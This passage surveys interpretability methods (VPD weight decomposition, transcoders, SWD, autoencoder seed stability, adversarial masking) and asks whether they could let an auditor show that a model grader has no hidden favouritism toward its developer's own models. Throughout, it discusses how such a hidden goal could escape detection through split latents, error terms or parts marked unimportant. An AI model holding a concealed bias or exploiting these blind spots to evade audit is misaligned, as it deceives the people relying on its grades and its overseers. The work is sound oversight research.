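The researchers keep the two reconstruction weights fixed at 0.5 and adjust the other settings. The weight on importance, the main learning rate and the adversary's learning rate usually need the most tuning. If the weight on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the outputs poorly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once.

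The next three settings are easier to get right. The frequency weight can start at half the importance weight. The number of subcomponents should be larger than necessary, ideally no more than twice the number needed. The researchers raise the remainder weight tenfold at a time until the subcomponents reproduce the outputs almost perfectly when all are kept whole.

They judge each run mainly by the error under a fresh adversary and the number of important subcomponents per token. They warn against training on a third measure, the error when the importances themselves are used as masks. They found that training can almost eliminate this error without the subcomponents capturing any more of the model's computation.

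### What the decomposition contains

The decomposed model has four layers with six attention heads each and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On an average token, 205 were important, or 2.1% of the live ones. The second layer has only 848 live subcomponents, compared with more than 3,400 in both the first and the last.

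The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. In a model this small, that matrix holds more than half of the weights. Storing the subcomponents takes about 121 million numbers, about four times as many as the 28 million weights they replace. Attribution-based decomposition would take about 1.1 trillion numbers for the same number of components, because each component would be as large as the 24 matrices together.

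The researchers measured how well the subcomponents predict text without the delta-components.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" expresses a loss as the fraction of the original model's training needed to reach it. A figure of 12% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so tiny differences in loss near the end correspond to a lot of compute. For this model, the last 0.01 nats of improvement took 18% of the training.

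The researchers could find only one other method with a published figure to compare. The GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained in 2024 recovered 10% while replacing an activation at just one layer. VPD recovers 12% with only the important subcomponents of all four layers, or 27% with random masks. These figures favour VPD, but the comparison is loose. As the researchers point out, it assumes that both models were about equally far from the most efficient use of their training compute. A four-layer model also has far less in it for a decomposition to lose than GPT-4 does.

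The gap between the rows matters more to an auditor. Removing the unimportant subcomponents raises the cross-entropy from 2.72 to 2.94, and keeping random fractions of them lowers it to 2.84, so together they do affect the predictions. The total increase of 0.23 nats over the original is about 3,500 times the increase the two-direction grader would show if it lost its verdict in one grading out of 10,000. The leftover is easier to study because it is in a fixed place, but it is still large enough to contain a goal.

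Adding subcomponents did not increase the number in use. The researchers trained versions with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and each ended up with 6,500 to 7,000 that were active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. The masks explain the difference. If training replaced one real mechanism with 50 narrow copies, only one of them important on any given token, masking would leave the other 49 partly switched on, and their combined output would be too large and point the wrong way.

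The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. A language model was given several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and had to identify the exception. Counting only importances above 0.1, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained locally and better than transcoders trained end to end. A language model also wrote labels of up to eight words for the 10,000 most frequently important subcomponents, using at most 30 examples for each. It missed, for instance, that two query subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text. The remaining subcomponents are important too rarely to label reliably.

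### One behaviour across several heads

Weight decomposition has its clearest advantage over dictionaries in attention layers. Each head in a layer computes a query for the current token and a key for every token up to and including it. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and the scores determine how much information the head copies from each token. Researchers have usually studied one head at a time, although a model doesn't have to confine each job to one head.

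VPD splits the query matrix and the key matrix into subcomponents, which turns every score into a sum over pairs:

score = sum over all pairs of (query strength × match × key strength)

The query strength is the current token's activation along the query subcomponent's V, and the key strength is the other token's activation along the key subcomponent's V. The match measures how well the two subcomponents' outputs align in a given head. It also depends on the distance between the tokens, because this model rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so every score in every head is the sum of at most 720 interpretable terms and a remainder.

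One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others put a good deal of theirs there too. To find out how the heads do this, the researchers looked at the query and key subcomponents with the largest weights. Both are important on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). In several heads, their match is strong between nearby tokens and weak or negative between distant ones.

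They then tested the pair by ablation. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Subtracting only this pair's term from the attention scores also destroyed that attention. Someone studying the heads separately would have found one "previous-token head" and several weaker copies, but a single pair of subcomponents accounts for all of them.

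The researchers also asked whether the heads copy the same information. They compared the directions each head reads from and writes to, weighted by how much real activations vary along them. The directions the heads read from overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly less, and the directions they write to overlap slightly more. This hints that each head carries different information forward, but the researchers call the effects very weak.

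The same query subcomponent also matches a key subcomponent that is important on punctuation, brackets and newlines, about 16% of all tokens. In most heads, this pair directs attention to recent boundaries in the text. The model probably uses this for tasks such as closing brackets.

The finding is useful for an audit but easy to overrate. If the grader carried the name of an answer's author forward to the verdict through several heads, an auditor who checked heads one at a time could miss it, and the transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues would leave it out. Decomposing the attention weights might expose it. However, a pair labelled "looks at the previous token" is active almost all the time and moves whatever information is there. To learn whether that includes authorship, the auditor has to read the value subcomponents, of which this layer has 226.

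VPD can also group subcomponents into larger components. A clustering procedure merges two groups whenever this shortens the description of which parts the model uses. In one case it joined subcomponents from the second and third layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. But the procedure counts only how often parts are important on the same token. If some of the grader's subcomponents detected an author's name at one token and others raised the grade at another, these counts would give no basis for joining them.

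### Attribution graphs

To follow a prediction through the whole model, the researchers draw attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens. They calculate the strength of a connection by taking the slope of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's, counting only the direct path, and multiplying it by both the activation and the importance of the earlier subcomponent.

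For "The princess lost her crown", the researchers pruned the graph to 150 subcomponents that matter for predicting "her" after "lost". The strongest path starts at "princess", passes through the first layer's MLP, and reaches "lost" through attention in the last layer. Query and key subcomponents that are active almost everywhere direct this attention, so the model moves the princess's gender with the same general mechanism it uses to attend to the previous token. Removing the path's final subcomponent from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". The second-strongest path runs from "lost" through MLPs and appears to make pronouns more likely after that verb. The researchers did not try to understand the complete graph.

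They also say that an attribution graph is not a computational graph. A connection records how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that links them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph. Slopes can also be misleading, as they can in attribution-based decomposition, especially where an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

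An auditor who wants to rule out favouritism needs the missing function, because a graph of one fair grading can show that authorship contributed nothing to that grade, but not what the same connection would do if the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

### Editing the emoticons

If a subcomponent is a working part of the model, changing it should change the behaviour in a predictable way. The researchers tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, always predicting "o" after a colon that begins an emoticon. A colon has many other uses, so the edit has to depend on context.

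The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. Without any training, they replaced one subcomponent's writing direction U with the direction that makes the model predict "o", and left its reading direction V unchanged.

For comparison, they trained low-rank updates to the same matrix (LoRA, a common finetuning method that uses little compute) to predict "o" while changing nothing else. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on all other text.

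| Method | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
| LoRA with 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

Ordinary finetuning did better than editing once it had enough data. The researchers chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they describe it as cherry-picked. On the other hand, they used the first editing technique they tried, and the LoRA examples came from tokens identified using the subcomponent.

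The edit is good evidence that V responds to emoticons, but much weaker evidence about the original subcomponent's effect, because the researchers overwrote U. An auditor who found a subcomponent for the developer's own models would want to leave it unchanged and measure its effect on the grade.

### Sparse connections in larger models

In their announcement of VPD, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. The resources it needs are a reason for doubt. Decomposing the 67-million-weight model took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model was trained on. If the importance network had to stay eight times as large as its target, a model with 27 billion weights would need an importance network with more than 200 billion.

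A much cheaper method has already reached a model of that size, although only one matrix of it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB in which most entries of both A and B are zero. Their method, SWD, minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from sample texts, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. An algorithm from model compression improves A and B in turn and keeps only the largest entries. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

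VPD and SWD are therefore sparse in different ways. The model needs each VPD subcomponent on few tokens, though the subcomponent may connect to every input and output, whereas an SWD unit has few connections but can be active on any number of tokens. In GPT-2 small, SWD splits an MLP output matrix with 2.4 million weights into 768 units. At the main setting, each unit averages about 1,540 connections, compared with 3,840 for a dense rank-one part. SWD never uses more units than the matrix's smaller dimension, so it can't give every feature in superposition its own unit.

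SWD needs little text. For that GPT-2 matrix, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the rise in cross-entropy below 0.001, while transcoders of similar quality needed about two million. In Qwen3.5-27B, 2,048 tokens were enough for one MLP matrix in the middle of the model.

Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. They ranked the units by their estimated contribution to the correct answer, kept the top few and set the rest to their average values. SWD needed far fewer connections than the alternatives to reach the same performance. On a task about comparing years in GPT-2, with the other units set to zero, its sparser setting used 12,303 connections and a transcoder used 184,320. Counting connections favours a method designed to save them, and the transcoder's total comes from only 48 latents with 3,840 connections each. SWD's sparser setting also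 predicted ordinary text slightly worse.

They did check that the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix. Exact singular value decomposition, which is also the basis of a 2026 method called NaNA, and random exact splits both needed more connections than SWD.

The comparison with VPD is less informative, because the circuit tests used a version too altered to show much about the original. The original never matched the other methods' accuracy on the single GPT-2 matrix, even after 1.6 billion tokens. For the circuit tests, Yan and colleagues therefore replaced its output-based loss with a local one and used the importances directly as masks during training, a shortcut that VPD's developers warn against.

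Replacing a whole model was harder. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the errors built up and the cross-entropy reached 3.90. Finetuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained from the start with equally few weights. But the finetuning trained the model to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so an auditor would have to ask which model the findings describe, as with the adapted models of Chen and colleagues.

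SWD is less strict than VPD. It has no remainder component, so its parts add up only approximately to the original weights. It doesn't estimate which units matter on a given token or test whether the others can be removed in any combination. Its circuit tests switch off all the unselected units together, so a pair of units whose effects cancel can be missed. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units depend on the sample texts, the starting point and the sparsity limit, and that their results aren't guaranteed to cover rare, safety-relevant cases.

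The objective also brings back a weakness of local training. If a matrix reads both directions of the two-direction grader, a mistake in how it handles direction A counts 10,000 times as much as an equal mistake with direction B, because A's variance is 10,000 times larger. Yan and colleagues offer a variant that uses no text and minimises ‖W − AB‖², which treats all directions alike. With three quarters fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, this variant had a relative error in the weights of 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the version fitted to text. The text-fitted version predicted ordinary text better at high sparsity, but an auditor looking for a mechanism that sample texts never activate has reason to prefer the variant that uses no text.

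## Testing whether a decomposition follows the model's own computation

A decomposition can get perfect scores on the usual measures without describing the model at all. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the extreme example of a lookup table with one invented component for each training input, important only on that input. As with Braun and colleagues' 99 separately trained networks, one more component supplies the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other components. Every output matches the model's, although anyone could have invented those other components from the outputs alone.

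Suppose the table covers 10,000 gradings and the grader favoured its own family in 300 of them. The table would reproduce all 300 biased grades, but it would contain no component for favouritism.

The first test is to try the decomposition on new inputs, where a pure lookup table would fail. With random masks, the KL divergence of VPD's outputs from the original model's was 0.242 nats at the end of training and 0.238 on evaluation texts, so its subcomponents have not simply memorised their training data.

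Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every lookup table, though. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one that is right on every possible input. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose latents can write to the outputs of later layers as well as their own. The researchers trained one on a small hand-built network with four binary inputs, a, b, c and d. The network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the network on all 16 inputs, but its first-layer latents responded to particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, and its second-layer latents were never active. Finding this mismatch requires intervening inside the network. Blocking the first layer's results from reaching the second destroys the real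 network's answer, but it would make no difference if the network worked the way the transcoder does.

Partial lookup tables can also form by accident. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. With varied data, the transcoder learned the layer's real method. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent just for that point, and the ordinary latents for those three positions shifted so that they no longer activated on it. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent activates instead of three, even though the original layer had memorised nothing.

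Olah presents this result as preliminary, but it is still a concern for an audit because grading prompts repeat the same instructions thousands of times.

A memorising latent can match the layer's output on one input but fail when that input changes slightly. Suppose the latent adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the second input drops to 0.5, the right answer is (1, 0.5, 1), but this latent on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An auditor can therefore compare the slopes of the transcoder and the layer, which measure how much each output changes with each input. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched slopes to the training loss, the memorising latent disappeared, although some of the ordinary latents remained slightly off. An exact match may not be desirable in a real model, because superposition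 adds small irrelevant slopes that a good transcoder should leave out.

### Why training on a score weakens it as a test

The Goodhart objection to end-to-end training applies to any score that a method trains on. Suppose an auditor thinks a decomposition is 50% likely to be faithful, and that 90% of faithful decompositions but only 20% of unfaithful ones would get a good score on some test. A good score then raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. But if the method trains directly on that score, and 99% of both kinds score well as a result, a good score leaves the probability at 50%.

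A bad score on a measure used in training still counts against the decomposition, perhaps more than if the measure had been left out, because the decomposition was trained to avoid one. An auditor should therefore keep checking these measures, but treat a pass as a minimum requirement. The same applies to Olah's slopes once they are part of the loss. Olah notes that a transcoder could in principle learn to match the slopes artificially, using barely active latents with very large weights.

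The attribution graphs in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* show how misleading trained importance scores can be. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers used the scores as masks to search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her". They found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The same six also predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

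The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer when everything else is off. In the real model everything else is on, and some of it makes other words more likely, so a full explanation has to include whatever suppresses those words. Searching with random masks instead gave a set of 14 that failed just as badly. When the researchers included an adversary in the search, they found a set of 150 that did much better, at 0.443. That figure is probably optimistic, because it comes from the same kind of short adversarial search that they used to choose the set.

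An auditor who uses the wrong masks can conclude that a whole layer plays no part in a prediction when the model depends on it. In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket and gives the right token a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant subcomponents of the second layer's attention output cuts this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from their graph of the prediction. With the importances as masks, the probability stayed at almost 1, as if the layer played no part. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, which agrees with the model. An auditor testing whether an author's name affects a grade could make the same mistake and dismiss a layer that passes the name's influence on to the grade.

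### Changing the conditions

A match under the training conditions proves little, so the next test is to use the decomposition under different conditions. To do this, the researchers replaced all four of the small language model's MLPs with transcoders trained end to end. Each transcoder can read either the activation that the original model would have had at that layer or the activation altered by the errors of earlier transcoders. If every transcoder did the same job as its MLP, this choice would make little difference.

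The table shows the increase in cross-entropy under both conditions. The two figures for transcoders under their own training conditions are the best the researchers obtained.

| Decomposition | Reading original activations | Reading altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
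| VPD, important subcomponents only | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

An increase of 2.9 to 3.5 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token 18 to 33 times less probability than before. The transcoders that produced this increase had the best score in the table under their own conditions.

Training on altered activations teaches each transcoder to correct the errors of earlier ones. Suppose two layers should each add 1 to some quantity, but the first transcoder adds only 0.8. The second can learn to add 1.2, which brings the total to the correct 2. If the original first layer is then restored, the total becomes 2.2. An auditor reading the second transcoder's latents would find the layer's own computation mixed with corrections for an error the original model never makes.

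Transcoders trained one layer at a time can't learn such repairs. Replacing a single layer with its transcoder raised the cross-entropy by only 0.13 to 0.19, but replacing all four layers raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, because the errors added up.

Matched transcoders can beat VPD under the conditions they were trained in. With 16 latents per layer, transcoders trained on original activations increased cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. The researchers attribute this gap to VPD's faithfulness, since transcoders are allowed to compensate for their errors and VPD is not. This is plausible, but we would also expect these figures if VPD were simply a somewhat less accurate method trained under more varied conditions.

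VPD was trained under more varied conditions, because masking a random selection of matrices produces mixtures much like the ones in this test. Its stability is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, by the rule about trained scores. Hu and colleagues used bridging losses to train transcoders that tolerated partial replacement, so the failures in the table probably come from the training objective rather than from transcoders themselves. A fairer comparison would include transcoders trained with these losses.

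VPD also reproduces the model's internal activations reasonably well, although it isn't trained to do so. Under random masks, the mean squared error in these activations was 0.41, and adding this error to the training loss only reduced it to 0.33. If the decomposition had reached the right outputs by a completely different route, the added training term would probably have reduced the error much more.

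Passing these tests makes it unlikely that the parts depend on one another's errors. It doesn't show that the decomposition divides a layer's computation into the right parts, because two very different divisions of the same matrix can compute the same thing.

### Changing the number of parts

If the parts are real, letting the method use more parts should either reveal ones it had missed or change nothing, but it should not split the ones it had already found. To measure splitting, the researchers compared small and large decompositions of the same model and looked for parts of the small one that matched more than one part of the large one. They counted two parts as a match when the cosine similarity between their output directions was above 0.5.

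In transcoders with 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the live latents had several matches in transcoders with 32,000. For VPD, with the same eightfold difference in capacity, the figure was 2.7%. The conclusions were similar for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

The 2.7% is limited evidence against splitting, because a part with no match in the larger decomposition can't have several. A method that returned unrelated parts on every run would score close to zero, and VPD's parts resemble each other only loosely from one run to another. There is stronger evidence in the number of live subcomponents, which did not increase with extra capacity. The loose resemblance and the steady count together suggest that VPD settles on a stable number of parts, but not necessarily on the same parts.

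Splitting makes it easy for an auditor to miss a goal. Suppose a latent for "written by our own model" splits into 50 narrower ones, for code, poetry, legal summaries and so on. The auditor could give any of them a harmless label, and removing just one might not change the grades enough to notice. A method that passes this test avoids this problem, but it could still merge authorship with something else at every size.

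### Changing the seed

The random seed should not affect what an auditor finds, so the researchers trained each kind of decomposition with five seeds. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities across these pairs.

| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, local training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, local training | 0.61 |
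| Transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.35 |
| VPD, reading directions V | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions U | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

VPD scores slightly better than end-to-end transcoders and much worse than local ones, which is consistent with the instability that Braun and colleagues saw in end-to-end autoencoders. The whole subcomponents score lowest because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. For typical similarities of 0.52 and 0.48, the product is 0.25. All these scores are well above chance. Before training, the directions scored 0.13 and the whole subcomponents 0.01.

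The high score for local training may not carry over to larger dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. A claim that a model lacks a goal needs a list that is close to exhaustive.

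The average similarity between two dictionaries can hide a large group of latents with no counterpart, and comparing only the directions that latents write ignores what activates them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, which includes a latent only if its reading and writing directions both match those of a single latent in the other dictionary with a similarity above 0.7. An auditor should prefer that kind of count because a latent's label depends mostly on what activates it.

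A decomposition can also easily be stable without being faithful. Splitting a model into its individual neurons gives the same components every time. In the two-direction grader, local training at the wrong sparsity penalty would keep direction A and drop direction B with every seed, even though B decides the verdict.

### Could several decompositions be right?

The VPD researchers doubt that low similarity between seeds is necessarily a failure. They argue that neural networks have many equally good solutions, and that a single model may likewise have many faithful decompositions. They would prefer a method that is faithful to the model over one that gives consistent results across seeds.

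Philosophers of science have defended similar views for other fields. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for the one true decomposition and judge each one by how well it supports prediction and intervention. In an audit, this gives the researchers' view a testable consequence. Two valid decompositions may divide the grader differently, but they must yield the same prediction about how a given change to the model would affect the grade.

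Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different latents. Suppose one has two latents at right angles, and the other has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees within the plane. Each latent's best match in the other dictionary then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, even though both pairs span the plane. If the model represents authorship along the first dictionary's first latent, removing that latent removes all of the authorship component. In the second dictionary, removing either latent removes half of it, and removing both removes all of it. Auditors using different dictionaries would therefore agree as long as they tested the whole plane rather than single latents.

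Something like this happens in real autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random seeds. On average, a latent from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others, but that average mixes many latents that nearly always reappeared with a smaller group that almost never did. Although these unstable latents didn't reappear individually, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Removing them also did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable latents, even when four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they are active.

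This supports the benign view for typical latents but is less reassuring about rare ones. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A latent for a goal that is rarely relevant could easily be unstable, and a small average effect on next-token prediction is weak evidence of its effect on a grade. An auditor should therefore not dismiss a latent just because it is unstable.

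Research on circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, gives mixed evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether two binary inputs differ. Many circuits reproduced its output without error, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations. The paper also tested two algorithms against the network by changing intermediate values in both the network and the algorithm, then comparing the results. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

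These results could mean either that many explanations are right or that the tests are too weak to tell right explanations from wrong ones. The difference is crucial for an auditor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports the first reading. It found circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but perform the same function. In the experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable.

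Some of the variation may also come from how dictionaries are trained. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method that finds the best sparse combination separately for each activation. Its dictionaries were substantially more consistent across seeds on both language and vision models, and they recovered almost all of the true directions on artificial data. If a better training procedure removes a disagreement between dictionaries, that disagreement is not evidence that there are several valid answers.

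For VPD, the question is open. If different seeds merely divided the same larger mechanisms in different ways, grouping the subcomponents into components should have made the runs much more similar, but it raised their similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. This result doesn't support that explanation, though it isn't decisive because the researchers didn't tune the grouping carefully. A direct test would use each of the five runs to predict how specific changes to the model affect its outputs, then make the changes and check the predictions. If the predictions agreed and were correct, the differences between the runs' vectors would matter much less.

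An auditor could do this for the grader by identifying, in each run, the parts that carry information about authorship to the grade. If removing those parts from the original grader has the same effect for every run, the low similarity is harmless. If an authorship mechanism appears in one run but not in another, the auditor can't cite the second run as evidence that the grader lacks one.

### Removing what the method calls unimportant

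In the most demanding test, a fresh adversary searches for the most damaging way to remove the parts that VPD marks as unimportant, using the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch. The table shows how much the model's outputs changed as the search got longer.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original outputs |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

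The last two values are worse than random guessing. The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, and giving each the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most ln(50,277), or 10.8. After 160 steps, the model is confidently wrong, although the search changed only parts that were supposedly irrelevant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that VPD only partially meets its requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination.

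The researchers agree that the decomposition should be more robust, but they think complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit the noise from unused mechanisms. If 100 inactive circuits each randomly add +0.1 or −0.1 to the grader's log-odds of "pass", their combined effect is typically about 1 in either direction, but keeping only the positive contributions raises the log-odds by about 5. Keeping only the negative ones lowers the log-odds by about 5, which is enough to reduce a 99.3% chance of "pass" to about 50%.

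Using the same masks for every text is meant to prevent this, because a circuit that happens to push one text up will push another down. With 100 circuits and 128 texts, the best shared masks can push the average in a chosen direction by only about 0.35. But this push grows in proportion to the number of circuits, while ordinary noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 circuits, roughly the number of live subcomponents in the published decomposition, shared masks could push the average by about 35, compared with ordinary noise of about 10. So noise could account for some of the damage in the table, even with shared masks.

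Testing the masks on texts that weren't used in the search would show how much of the damage comes from exploiting noise. Masks that exploit noise should do little systematic damage on those texts, while masks that exploit a real defect should still do damage. The published figures measure the damage on the same batch that the search used, so they can't distinguish the two.

The researchers give another reason the test may be too harsh. VPD groups subcomponents into larger components only after training, but the search can remove each subcomponent separately. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism and balance each other, removing only one could do damage that removing the whole mechanism would not. The researchers don't know how much this matters in practice.

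### A threshold that an audit could defend

The researchers consider a decomposition robust enough if the removals people actually want to make are unlikely to be among the harmful ones. For example, someone removing a model's knowledge of biology chooses subcomponents by what they do on biology texts, and that choice is very unlikely to match the noise on unrelated texts by accident.

This standard is sensible for editing, but an auditor uses the label "unimportant" to decide what not to examine. When the auditor declares the grader free of favouritism, they have not examined anything with that label on that input. They therefore need to know how much all of it together could affect the grade, regardless of how likely anyone is to remove a particular combination.

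A fixed number of search steps would be hard to defend as a threshold. The published decomposition looks tolerable at 20 steps and disastrous at 160, and the audit gives no reason to prefer either number. The damage was still rising at 320 steps, so the worst case could be higher. An auditor could reasonably require the search to continue until further steps add almost no damage.

The KL divergence over all tokens is also the wrong measure here. It would penalise a decomposition for changes to punctuation and could miss a small, consistent change in the verdict. To test for favouritism, the auditor should search for masks that widen the gap between the grades given to the developer's own models and those given to rivals with equally good answers, then apply those masks to new pairs of answers. If the masks only added noise, they would affect both grades in a pair about equally on average,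 and the gap would disappear. If the gap persisted, parts labelled unimportant would be carrying information about authorship into the grade.

The auditor can set the limit by asking how much favouritism would matter. On a borderline answer, a shift of 0.1 in the log-odds changes the chance of a pass from 50% to 52.5%, and a shift of 0.5 changes it to 62%. A defensible rule might be that, once the search for masks has levelled off, none of the masks it finds may widen the gap on new pairs by more than 0.1. This limit is a judgement about harm, which the auditor can explain to the people affected by the grades much more easily than why 0.83 nats after 20 steps should be acceptable.

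## From a tested decomposition to a claim of absence

Suppose a decomposition of the grader has done well enough on new inputs, other seeds and adversarial masks to be worth using. The auditor still needs all four premises to conclude that favouritism is absent: the listed parts account for the grading, the leftover does nothing relevant, the first two premises hold on every input that matters, and someone has interpreted the parts correctly. Current methods give the first premise the most support and the third the least.

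### Accounting for the grades

A dictionary can score well on ordinary text but do badly on the task under audit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. On prompts for six tasks, such as two-digit addition, the dictionaries missed 6% of the variance at the first layer but 53% at layer 22. An auditor should therefore measure the dictionary on gradings.

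Even on the right texts, the effects of individual latents may not explain what they do together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries at one site in Gemma-3 1B, using a score for how badly the separate effects of latents explain their combined effect. This score correlated with sign errors in the predicted effect at 0.27 to 0.43, while the correlations for reconstruction error were all slightly negative. In a steering test on exam questions, adding up the effects of single latents left a residual of 0.64, and including pairs reduced it to 0.39. So testing 20 suspicious latents one at a time doesn't rule out a joint effect. Testing all 190 pairs as well would be easy, but 10,000 subcomponents have about 50 million pairs.

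The parts that matter can also change from one prompt to the next. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. For each prompt, they took the 10% of latents with the largest estimated effects, and 256 latents made this list for at least half of the prompts. Removing these 256 left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary. An auditor who looked for latents common to many biased gradings could likewise find only those that encode the grading instructions.

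Training on outputs, or briefly finetuning on them, strengthens the support for the functional version of this premise. Gated and Matryoshka designs give more accurate feature strengths and fewer gaps, but they are still trained to reconstruct the activation. The premise is best supported for weight decomposition, because its training removes parts in many combinations. However, when only VPD's important subcomponents are kept, the loss on text is 0.23 nats higher than the original model's.

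### A complete account that identifies nothing

An auditor can make any dictionary reproduce the model perfectly by adding back its error. If e = x − x̂, then

x = x̂ + e

holds by definition. It holds even for an empty dictionary, where e is the whole activation. The same is true of weights, since a decomposition with no subcomponents has a remainder Δ equal to W. In the two-direction grader, a dictionary that keeps only direction A has an error of +0.1 or −0.1 along B. With the error added back, the grader gets every verdict right, but the information that decides the verdict is in the part that nobody has described.

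Researchers often use this trick to trace circuits. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* method replaces parts of a model with transcoders and includes their errors as separate nodes in the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that such a replacement matches the original only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. In its graphs, the errors affect later nodes but nothing leads into them, so an auditor who traced a biased grade back to an error node could trace it no further. The method also keeps only enough nodes to cover 80% of the total influence, which could remove a weak path from author to grade.

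The error can also hide favouritism during ablations. Li and Subramani compute the error on the intact prompt and keep it fixed while they remove latents. If the error also encodes the author's identity, removing the authorship latent leaves that information in place, and the grade may not change. The auditor could test for this by grading the same answer under another author's name and inserting the error from that run into the original one. If the grade changes, the error carries information about authorship that the grader uses.

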